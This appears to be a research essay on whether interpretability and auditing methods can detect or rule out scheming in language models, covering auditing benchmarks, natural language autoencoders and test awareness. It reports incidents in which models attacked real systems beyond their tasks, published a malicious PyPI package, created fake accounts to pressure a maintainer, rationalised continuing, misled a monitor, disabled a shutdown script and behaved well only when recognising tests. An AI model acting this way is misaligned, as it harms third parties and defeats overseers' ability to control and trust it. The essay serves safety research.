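Although three teams won the 2025 game, it belongs in the top row because they were all looking for the same flaw. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so even an agent with a perfect score could miss almost a fifth of other behaviours. Repeated runs on one model measure only how reliably the agent finds that model's flaw. The best agent so far succeeded in 58% of runs.

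A miss rate of 14% may be good enough for some purposes. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the new model has such a flaw, and the method then finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.14}{0.10 \times 0.14 + 0.90} \approx 1.5\%$$

With the miss rate of AuditBench's default agent, about 65%, it would fall only to 6.7%.

This calculation assumes that the method never raises a false alarm, and neither Anthropic's 2025 game nor AuditBench tested that assumption. Every model in both had a flaw, and AuditBench's agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A real auditor has to be able to report that nothing is wrong. If the method raised a false alarm on half of all models without flaws, finding nothing would lower the chance to 3%.

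In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one of the sceptics doubted that evidence from the field would shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the research went well. If a method raises no false alarms and misses 14% of flaws, a search that finds nothing shifts the odds by a factor of about seven. A factor of ten requires a miss rate of 10% or less, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 29 finds in a row, which seems a fairly small number.

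But the formula works only if the test flaws are like a random sample of the ones an auditor will meet, so the 29 flaws would have to resemble real scheming. Results from tests on flattery and political bias, trained in over a few thousand examples, can't be used to estimate how often the method would catch a flaw that emerged by itself and that the model conceals well. If the method misses nine in ten of those, a clean audit lowers a 10% risk to 9%.

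## Explaining what deployed models actually did

When a model misbehaves without being trained to, the flaw is realistic, but investigators have no known answer to check their explanation against. In a comment on his 2023 proposal for a safety standard, Hubinger suggested that explaining such failures could be the standard. Developers would have to be able to explain each failure after it happened, rather than show in advance that they understood the model. Hubinger credited the idea to a conversation with Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

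This is weaker than what Hubinger first asked for, but it could still be hard to meet because developers could not choose which failures to explain. Any unexplained failure would count against them, even one that happened a thousand steps into a long task. Hubinger hoped that a developer who could explain exactly why all past failures occurred might understand its models well enough to prevent a catastrophic one.

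He thought this might be enough if AI progress is slow, since the standard relies on small failures coming before large ones. If a model's first serious attempt to seize its developer's servers succeeds, an explanation comes too late. The standard also covers only failures that somebody notices. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator.

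### Turning an activation into sentences

A transcript contains what a model did and any reasoning it wrote down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to look for things the model did not write down. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English.

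An NLA involves three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, stays as it is. The other two learn to translate:

1. The target reads a text, and the researchers copy its activation $h$ at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. They insert $h$ into the prompt of the second copy, the verbalizer, where the vector for a token would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description, $z$, of up to about 500 tokens.
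3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only $z$ and turns it back into a vector, $R(z)$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when $R(z)$ is close to $h$, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

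So most of the activation can be reconstructed from the English description, but the description may still be false. It doesn't even have to be readable to score well, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

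Readable descriptions can still be wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Training may penalise a mistake like this only slightly, because the name of a Korean chronicle still gives the reconstructor the right general topic. Consistent with this, deleting false claims that were related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. False claims about the text remained common throughout training, even as the score improved. Claims were right more often when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

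These checks work only for claims about the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked against any passage. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could draw its own conclusions from an activation and report them as if the activation already contained them. SAEs and probes are much simpler and presumably less prone to this. The summaries used at the start of training may also add a bias, since the researchers got them by asking what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about".

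Even a correct description covers only what one activation contains at one moment, not the mechanism that produced it.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that NLAs indicated awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and on 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude does destructive things such as deleting important files. In the second test, Claude never mentioned being tested. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was under 1%.

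These percentages depend heavily on a counting rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one token suggested awareness. If the tokens were independent and 0.6% of them had such descriptions, the rule would flag 26% of transcripts. With ten tokens per transcript, the same rate would flag about 6%. The rule can also miss awareness that is evident in the text. In a test that gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, NLAs flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of what Claude wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

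The comparisons are fairly reliable. Rewriting test prompts to make them more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tested. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised it, and subtracting that direction lowered it. The NLAs evidently detect something related to testing. But one of the SWE-bench descriptions counted as aware said only that the text fitted the benchmark's format. A model can recognise a well-known set of problems without suspecting that somebody is watching, and neither the recognition nor the suspicion shows that it would have acted differently otherwise.

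NLAs also helped in the auditing game with the model trained to please its grader. An AI auditor without access to the training data identified the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, and in under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress on a hard version of the game, although the auditor still failed in most attempts. The result also depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose.

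### A malicious package on PyPI

One of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved Claude Mythos 5, then among its most capable models. Its task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a secret. The instructions said it had no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and it did. Over roughly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 searched for a phone number, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, and eventually published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

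While Mythos 5 was attacking real systems, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting) described the internet as an elaborate simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the model had attacked the systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on the model's stated beliefs to make such strong claims about its actual beliefs. The second investigation examined whether Mythos 5 had really mistaken the systems for part of the exercise.

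Much of the investigators' evidence came from questioning fresh copies of Mythos 5. When they showed the copies each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs that a system was real, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of the task.

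The investigators examined the model's activations. Its reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a "this is real" signal, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. A second tool measured how closely an activation resembled those that typically come before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The investigators also replayed the transcript and interrupted it to ask the model about possible harm. In 103 (4%) of the 2,430 replies that denied any harm, NLAs repeatedly indicated that the model was rationalising.

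Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might just summarise the reply, which was a justification for continuing. The "this is real" signals are also ambiguous. In one, which referred to a real Stripe checkout page, "real" might only mean that the page had loaded properly.

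A verbalizer might also conclude by itself that the evidence is real, even if the original model had not. It normally starts as a copy of the model under investigation but sees a single activation instead of the whole transcript, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 called most of the evidence real when they saw it out of context. A useful control would be to run Mythos 5 on a similar task in an environment that really is simulated and count how often the NLA produces "this is real" there.

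Anthropic did have a comparison for another of the incidents. An unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether its internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into other organisations' systems. Investigators later asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 replies it answered no but carried on, and NLAs indicated rationalisation in 10 of these. NLAs gave no reliable sign of rationalisation in replies where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but those replies contained no argument for continuing that an NLA could have described as rationalisation. Apart from the 10 replies and one point in the original transcript, the white-box analysis found no sign that the model was hiding doubts.

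In both cases, the model's internals provided evidence that did not depend on its own account, and that evidence supported the same conclusion as the questioning. It did not settle whether either model "knew". Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Anthropic also could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in how it had trained its models.

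### Fake accounts on GitHub

Mythos 5 also behaved worst in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, during another hacking exercise, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

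To find out what role alignment failures had played, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated versions of the test and questioned models placed in them. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers obtained this strong evidence of a problem from the model's behaviour and written reasoning.

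Newer models behaved better in tests by both Anthropic and AISI, but it is unclear why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. In Anthropic's own replication of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The successors did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

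White-box methods should be able to help here. For its recent models, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test affected a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Recognising a test is much more worrying if it makes the model behave better than if the model would have done the same anyway.

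### Telling a correct account from a persuasive one

A wrong explanation of a real incident may convince everyone who reads it, and it can also mislead software. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated.

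A transcript may not show whether a model sincerely believed that nobody real was involved or used that as an excuse. If it went ahead only because of a sincere belief, evidence that the target is real should make it less likely to continue. Anthropic's investigators tested this by editing the PyPI transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, then letting the model continue from there. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model took the next step towards an attack in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos 5 went ahead only because it thought nobody real was involved.

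However, when the investigators added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt about this as permission to continue. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier. So part of the explanation may be that the model tends to carry on with whatever it is already doing. These experiments reveal more about what would have prevented the attack than any description of the model's activations does.

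Researchers can also intervene on the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit an NLA's description from $z$ to $z'$, run both through the reconstructor, and add the difference to the model's activation:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{R(z') - R(z)}{\|R(z') - R(z)\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something the model was using to decide. The behaviour itself was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

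The corresponding experiment on Mythos 5 would change "this is real" to "this is simulated" in its NLA descriptions and check whether the model attacks more readily. If nothing changed, the hidden doubt may exist only in the verbalizer's output, or it may not influence the decision. The edit could also fail because the description, even if good, came from the wrong layer. In another experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

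In the most convincing explanation of a natural failure, researchers traced the problem to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They guessed that somebody had translated foreign-language prompts into English for training but left the replies in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. An explanation that was merely plausible probably would not have led them to those examples.

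Hubinger had suggested going further by testing whether developers can fix a failure by removing training data and adding none. Removing the right examples requires knowing what caused the failure, whereas adding examples of good behaviour can suppress a problem that nobody understands. Running the full test on a frontier model would mean repeating some of the world's most expensive training runs, and Hubinger had no cheaper approximation to offer.

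## Why proponents and skeptics read the same results differently

Researchers on both sides of this dispute mostly accept the same results. Leo Gao, who wants to understand neural networks completely, was first author of the study in which GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute when an SAE's output replaced some of its activations. Neel Nanda, whose team no longer works towards complete understanding, co-wrote the study of the French neuron. The two sides disagree about how good an explanation has to be, and their answers depend a lot on what they want to use it for.

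### Gao: keep making the tests harder

Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but doesn't think the field needs one yet. Nobody has a good definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) either, and AI companies have still made very rapid progress by raising their scores on imperfect tests. Gao argues that interpretability researchers could do the same, because they already have tests that no method comes close to passing, and every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of. One test runs a model on activations predicted from written descriptions of its features and requires it to perform as well as before. Another applies causal scrubbing, or something stricter, to a circuit and also requires performance to stay the same.

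Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and Gao sees progress as passing gradually stricter ones. Gao cites the advance from the Mary-and-John circuit, which uses 26 whole attention heads, to circuits in weight-sparse models, which use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for tasks of roughly similar complexity. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Patterns that recur in it might make GPT-2 easier to explain.

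Gao also sees a problem with incentives. A researcher who adopts a stricter test may work much harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one, so the field has to reward rigour for its own sake. Shlegeris gave a similar reason why so few people took up causal scrubbing.

Gao argues that mechanistic understanding is worth pursuing even if cruder methods are useful sooner. Gao compares the cruder methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Mechanistic understanding is more like a proper debugger, which lets a programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao expects it to help most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming. Gao also expects it to stay useful for longer, because developers who know why an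 alignment method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

This is a good argument for continuing the research, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular model is safe, because passing harder and harder tests doesn't show how many are left. Gao grants that full understanding might not be possible, and treats the attempt as a major gamble that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

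### DeepMind: judge methods by what they can do

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also wants measurable progress, but would judge a method by its performance on a proxy task, a problem that researchers can attempt today and that stands in for one they will face with future systems. A proxy task is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about the future problem. The team found the results of ambitious reverse engineering disappointing, including its own, and thinks most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length.

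They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and building something complicated only when those fail.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood Sonnet 4.5 very incompletely, but well enough to partly repair a test that had stopped working. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not produce a better one, although people had worked on them for years partly in the hope that they would.

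Some of the 8% may have been a side effect of changing the activations rather than behaviour the model had been hiding. Nanda and colleagues call checking for this a core difficulty.

Another of the DeepMind team's cases required no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always allowed it.

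Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to continue reverse engineering as one bet among several, but would judge it by how much it helps with tasks rather than by how accurately it reconstructs activations. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team wrote that "near-complete understanding" is not necessary for significant impact. Nanda defended the field in the 2023 debate but is now quite pessimistic about its original aim. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

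### Greenblatt and Shlegeris: look at what is left over

Greenblatt and Shlegeris made their case in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* partly with Nanda's own French neuron. A large model has many neurons that respond to French, and they can't all be doing the same job, so each probably does something more specific. If somebody predicted a neuron's activity from the label "French" and subtracted the prediction from the real activity, the sceptics expected the difference to contain much of what makes the neuron useful to the model. If so, the label is true but leaves out the neuron's main function.

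Nanda agreed with most of this. He had offered the neuron as evidence that models have more structure than a random network, and the sceptics accepted that. But they thought safety required a much higher standard, and they asked why explaining half of a component's effect should count as a good sign.

Nanda suggested that superposition might be causing the mess, in which case much better SAEs could clear it up. The sceptics called this coherent, but pointed out that optimism would then rest on a prediction about future tools rather than on the results so far. The later 10% figure for GPT-4 favours the sceptics. Cammarata would answer that SAEs were the wrong solution to a misdiagnosed problem. That is possible, but it would also have to be shown by the sceptics' test, which requires someone to pick neurons at random and explain each of them, including its connections, to a very high standard.

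Greenblatt thinks decent results on randomly chosen parts of a model would bring the field much closer to success, even if the work were extremely laborious. He considers the published examples heavily cherry-picked and still not very good. The best-known explanation of curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines, recovered about half of the loss. He guesses that it captures well under 10% of what they learned in training.

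These criticisms are not a call to stop the research. One sceptic was happy to support the field before its methods could compete with others, provided that someone eventually compared them and took the result seriously.

### Anthropic: interpretability for present-day safety

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how those components produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now focuses more on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and is starting research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

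Lindsey's main reason is that developers doing safety work today need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models.

One worry is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less reliable as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that the need for monitors that inspect activations directly has become more urgent.

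Lindsey also points to the growing number of incidents, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to investigate these incidents and explain their causes to the public. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context led to the decision.

None of these reasons for doing the new work requires full decomposition to be impossible. The DeepMind team's reasons differ in that they include disappointment with the results. Lindsey's worry about unwritten reasoning also raises a doubt about DeepMind's advice. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, but this might fail on a model that does most of its reasoning without writing it out.

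### Could the unexplained part be the dangerous part?

The sceptics fear that scheming, like whatever else separates GPT-4 from its predecessors, could sit in the last 2% of the loss.

A reasonable counterargument is that scheming should leave larger traces than a rarely used fact, because a model has to represent its aims and its situation and use both over many steps. Refusal and the recognition of tests both turned out to depend heavily on simple directions. But researchers found those directions by looking for concepts they could already name, so the examples are weak evidence about the concepts they have missed.

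The size of the remainder is a poor guide to what matters, which is whether it affects the decisions people are worried about. Suppose a model does something dangerous at one token in a million, and an explanation that omits the cause predicts those tokens 10 nats worse. The average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. On the illustrative scaling curve from the replacement tests, an explanation with no other fault would have a compute-equivalent of 99.98%, well above the 90% that Greenblatt asks for. So the sceptics are right that a large remainder is a warning, but a small one would not be much reassurance.

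Researchers could test that with model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws. They would replace a model's activations with only the explained part and see whether the flaw survives. If the flaw disappeared while the model's other abilities remained, the explanation would have missed something the flaw depends on. If dozens of very different flaws survived, the sceptics' worry would be somewhat weaker. The experiment would need a control, because inserting an SAE damages a model generally, and that damage alone might remove a flaw. Adding errors of the same size and statistical shape as the SAE's, as Lee and Heimersheim did for GPT-2, would show how much of the effect is general damage. Planted flaws may also be simpler than natural ones, so a good result would be weaker evidence about natural flaws.

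### Are good averages enough?

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 overview of AI safety research, classes reverse engineering as an approach aimed at the worst case. Yet nearly all the field's headline numbers are averages, including loss recovered, circuit faithfulness and even the causal scrubbing score that Gao wants researchers to pursue. A perfect result on Gao's tests would still be an average over some collection of text.

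For many purposes an average is fine. For example, if a tool catches more misbehaviour than a developer's current monitors, the developer should use it. In the comments on DeepMind's post, a critic complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer aspire to solve misalignment. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from partial improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI without completely solving anything.

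A scheming model might choose when to fail. An ordinary bug causes harm about as often as its trigger occurs, so a developer can use its average failure rate to estimate roughly what to expect. That average can't be used to predict the behavior of a model that waits for a good opportunity, as Hubinger feared one might. Average-case and worst-case tests can also give very different results. Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition, for example, held up far better against random deletions than against the most damaging ones.

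Proofs cover the worst case, but nobody has shown how to extend compact proofs about tiny one-layer models to a frontier model. Requiring proof now would therefore mean not deploying any frontier model. Some people would accept that, but it is a policy decision that interpretability results alone can't settle.

A test stricter than an average but weaker than a proof seems feasible. Researchers could publish an explanation with its predictions, then pay other people, or run AI agents, to find inputs on which the predictions fail. They could then plot how large the errors become as the search gets longer. If the errors stopped growing early, that would be much better evidence than a good average, though a longer or cleverer search might still find larger ones. If they kept growing, as they did for the weight decomposition, nobody should rely on the explanation against an adversary.

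How much this matters depends on whether the developer can correct a failure after it happens. A company that can withdraw a faulty coding assistant the next day can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a system able to copy itself out of the company's control.

### Can people who find flaws also rule them out?

It is easier to confirm that a model has a flaw than to confirm that it has none. If an SAE feature leads an auditor to suspect that a model optimizes for its grader's approval, the auditor can try a few prompts and see whether it does. If the behavior appears, the finding holds even if the feature was misleading or mislabelled. An auditor who finds nothing has no similar way to tell whether the model has no flaw or the tools can't detect it.

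This asymmetry explains why people draw different conclusions from auditing games. Nanda and colleagues count the 2025 game, which three teams passed, as a proxy task that tests understanding directly. Sceptics care more about how much a clean result should reassure anybody. One doubted that even successful interpretability research would shift the odds against scheming by as much as a factor of ten.

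A 10% chance of scheming is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that lowers those odds by a factor of ten makes them 1 to 90, a probability of 1.1%. The same evidence would take someone who started at 50% down to 9%. Getting from 10% to 0.1% requires a factor of 111. If the sceptic is right, interpretability could be very valuable and still fall well short of ruling out scheming for anyone who was seriously worried to begin with.

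But interpretability only has to add to the evidence from other methods. Suppose a model has a 10% risk of a flaw, and black-box auditing finds nothing, which divides the odds of a flaw by seven. The risk falls to about 1.6%. If a white-box method that catches two thirds of the flaws black-box auditing misses, and raises no false alarms, also finds nothing, the odds fall by another factor of three and the risk drops to about 0.5%. Even a modest tool is therefore worth having if it catches flaws that developers' existing tools miss, but a clean result from it adds almost nothing if it misses the same flaws they do.

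Researchers therefore need to measure how much the methods overlap, and existing auditing games provide some discouraging evidence. On AuditBench's hardest models, white-box tools didn't raise the agent's success rate at all. To settle the question, researchers would need games that include models with no flaw, so that they can count false alarms as well as misses, and models with flaws ranging from obvious to carefully concealed. They would then report which flaws each method catches that the others miss. A steep fall in detection as concealment improves would support the skeptics, since real scheming would presumably be well concealed.

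Developers already have to make such judgements. In a part of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* dated February 2026, Anthropic (2026) states that its alignment assessments and monitoring are good enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "very low (though not negligible)". That judgement is based on many kinds of evidence, and it would be useful to know how much higher the estimated risk would be without the interpretability results.

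### Who could read a complete explanation?

Greenblatt's estimate of 200,000 pages for a trillion-parameter model assumes that an explanation can be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model. Human concepts allow some compression, but he thinks the amount is limited. At 250 words a minute, one person could read those pages, about 100 million words, in a little over three working years, and a hundred people could divide them up and finish in about two weeks. Noticing that a detail on page 12 changes the meaning of one on page 180,000 would be harder than getting through the reading.

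A commenter on Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability argued that full understanding is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model without handing the job to another system, because models absorb too much of the world's detail for one person to hold in mind. Gao might reply that the person only has to be able to look up what each question requires. The commenter thought this fails too, because being sure of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, so the person would still have to account for all the detail.

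Researchers can still hope for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter had become less optimistic about this because of self-repair and attention heads that suppress the right answer, both of which make it hard to tell what a component contributes. And if people settle for well-supported answers, the commenter saw little reason to call the result ambitious rather than pragmatic. The objection seems right about the word "full". It doesn't count much against the research, most of which the commenter liked and wanted to continue.

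An AI could read the 200,000 pages. Greenblatt's description of success includes being able to query the explanation, which suggests a searchable database more than a book. Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale no human team could manage, and agents already write most of the descriptions. But people would then need to trust the AI's answers, which is a problem if the purpose was to find out whether AIs can be trusted. The AI may also not be competent enough, since agents on AuditBench repeatedly had evidence that pointed to the flaw and failed to see what it meant.

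People can still check an AI reader's claim that something is present without redoing the work behind it. If the reader reports that a particular group of neurons makes the model refuse harmless questions about medicine, somebody can ablate those neurons and ask the model some of these questions. But nobody can spot-check a claim that something is absent, such as a report that nothing in 200,000 pages leads to sabotage. Using several unrelated AI readers would help, unless they all miss the same things.

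Researchers could test whether long explanations are useful before anyone writes a complete one. They could give AI readers a detailed account of a medium-sized model, ask about behaviour that depends on two distant parts of it, and check the answers by experiment. If readers with the full account did no better than readers with a ten-page summary, the extra length would be useless in practice. It would also help to know how quickly explanations grow with model size. If models of different sizes reuse the same patterns, as Gao hopes, a model ten times larger might need only a slightly longer account.

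### What happens to a score when people try to raise it

Any of these tests might stop working once researchers compete to score well on it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only reacts when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every lie from a model that doesn't write them. They recommend that researchers regularly look for ways to succeed at their task without achieving the real goal, and change the task when this happens.

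*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that endorses DeepMind's approach, calls this the one risk that runs through the whole approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that researchers can't really pursue both understanding and better scores, because the pursuit of scores takes over. It uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as an example of a method that achieves neither, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the verbalizer may make up the thoughts it reports. These problems are real, but the conclusion seems too strong. NLAs also helped researchers find mistranslated training data that nobody had been looking for, which is a much more substantial result than a better score.

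Gao expects every metric to turn out to have flaws, after which researchers will need a stricter one. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey instead finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end of a project but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Cammarata is similarly wary of his own 90% figure. He included it because early reviewers felt lost without a number, and he warns readers not to optimise it or rely on it too much.

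Through much of 2024, people working on SAEs relied on one kind of score to improve them, the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. The error kept falling, but Nanda and colleagues couldn't work out what a lower, still nonzero error meant for anything they wanted to do. They had predicted, for example, that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but most of the time they didn't. Nanda and colleagues now think they would have progressed much faster if they had used proxy tasks.

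Bushnaq had already warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that SAEs looked far worse when their performance was measured in training compute. Gao basically agreed, called loss recovered against zero ablation "quite wonky", and proposed also judging SAEs by whether people can explain when each feature is active. Nanda agreed too, but said it was hard to find the right scaling curve for converting loss into compute. He thought the field did not know how to evaluate an SAE.

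The tests still give very different impressions of the same method:

| Test | Result for SAEs |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered, GPT-4 | 98.2% |
| Compute-equivalent, the same SAE | 10% |
| Running GPT-2 Small on simple descriptions of its features | Slightly better than a table of token pairs |
| Comparison with randomly initialised networks | Similar scores in many settings |
| Classifying unfamiliar data | By and large no advantage |
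| The 2025 auditing game | Helped one person find the hidden objective in 90 minutes |
| AuditBench | Clear help with one flaw, but the best tools were black-box |

These results are compatible. An investigator needs only one revealing feature to find a hidden objective, and a dictionary that misses most of the model can still contain that feature, but a dictionary has to capture nearly everything to replace a layer of GPT-4. People can therefore fairly call SAEs a success or a failure, depending on whether they want leads for an investigation or a complete account of the model. The DeepMind team takes a middle position and considers SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things but usually not the best choice when researchers already know what they are looking for.

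Researchers who relied on any single row of the table would have been misled. Keeping some tests secret is a partial safeguard. One group would develop a method using the public tests, and another would occasionally run it on hidden tests with different models and different flaws. The public scores are probably still informative as long as both sets of scores rise together, but if only the public scores rise, the public tests should be replaced.

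### Goals that fix a criterion in advance

People could argue less about results if they agreed beforehand on what would count as success. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 includes no way to measure "most". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* had a broader alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which the company retired on 19 October 2026 while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. In its closing assessment, Anthropic wrote, "Interpretability methods have become an important part of our overall alignment assessment methodology", and added that all recent system cards feature such evidence. Readers can check this in the system cards, but it would be true even if the evidence were weak.

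The company had also used model organisms to test its arguments that its models are aligned, though "not as extensively as we had intended". The only replacement it has announced for the goal so far is keeping the public constitution up to date. Forecasting sites don't seem to have a question that defines what would count as understanding a frontier model either.

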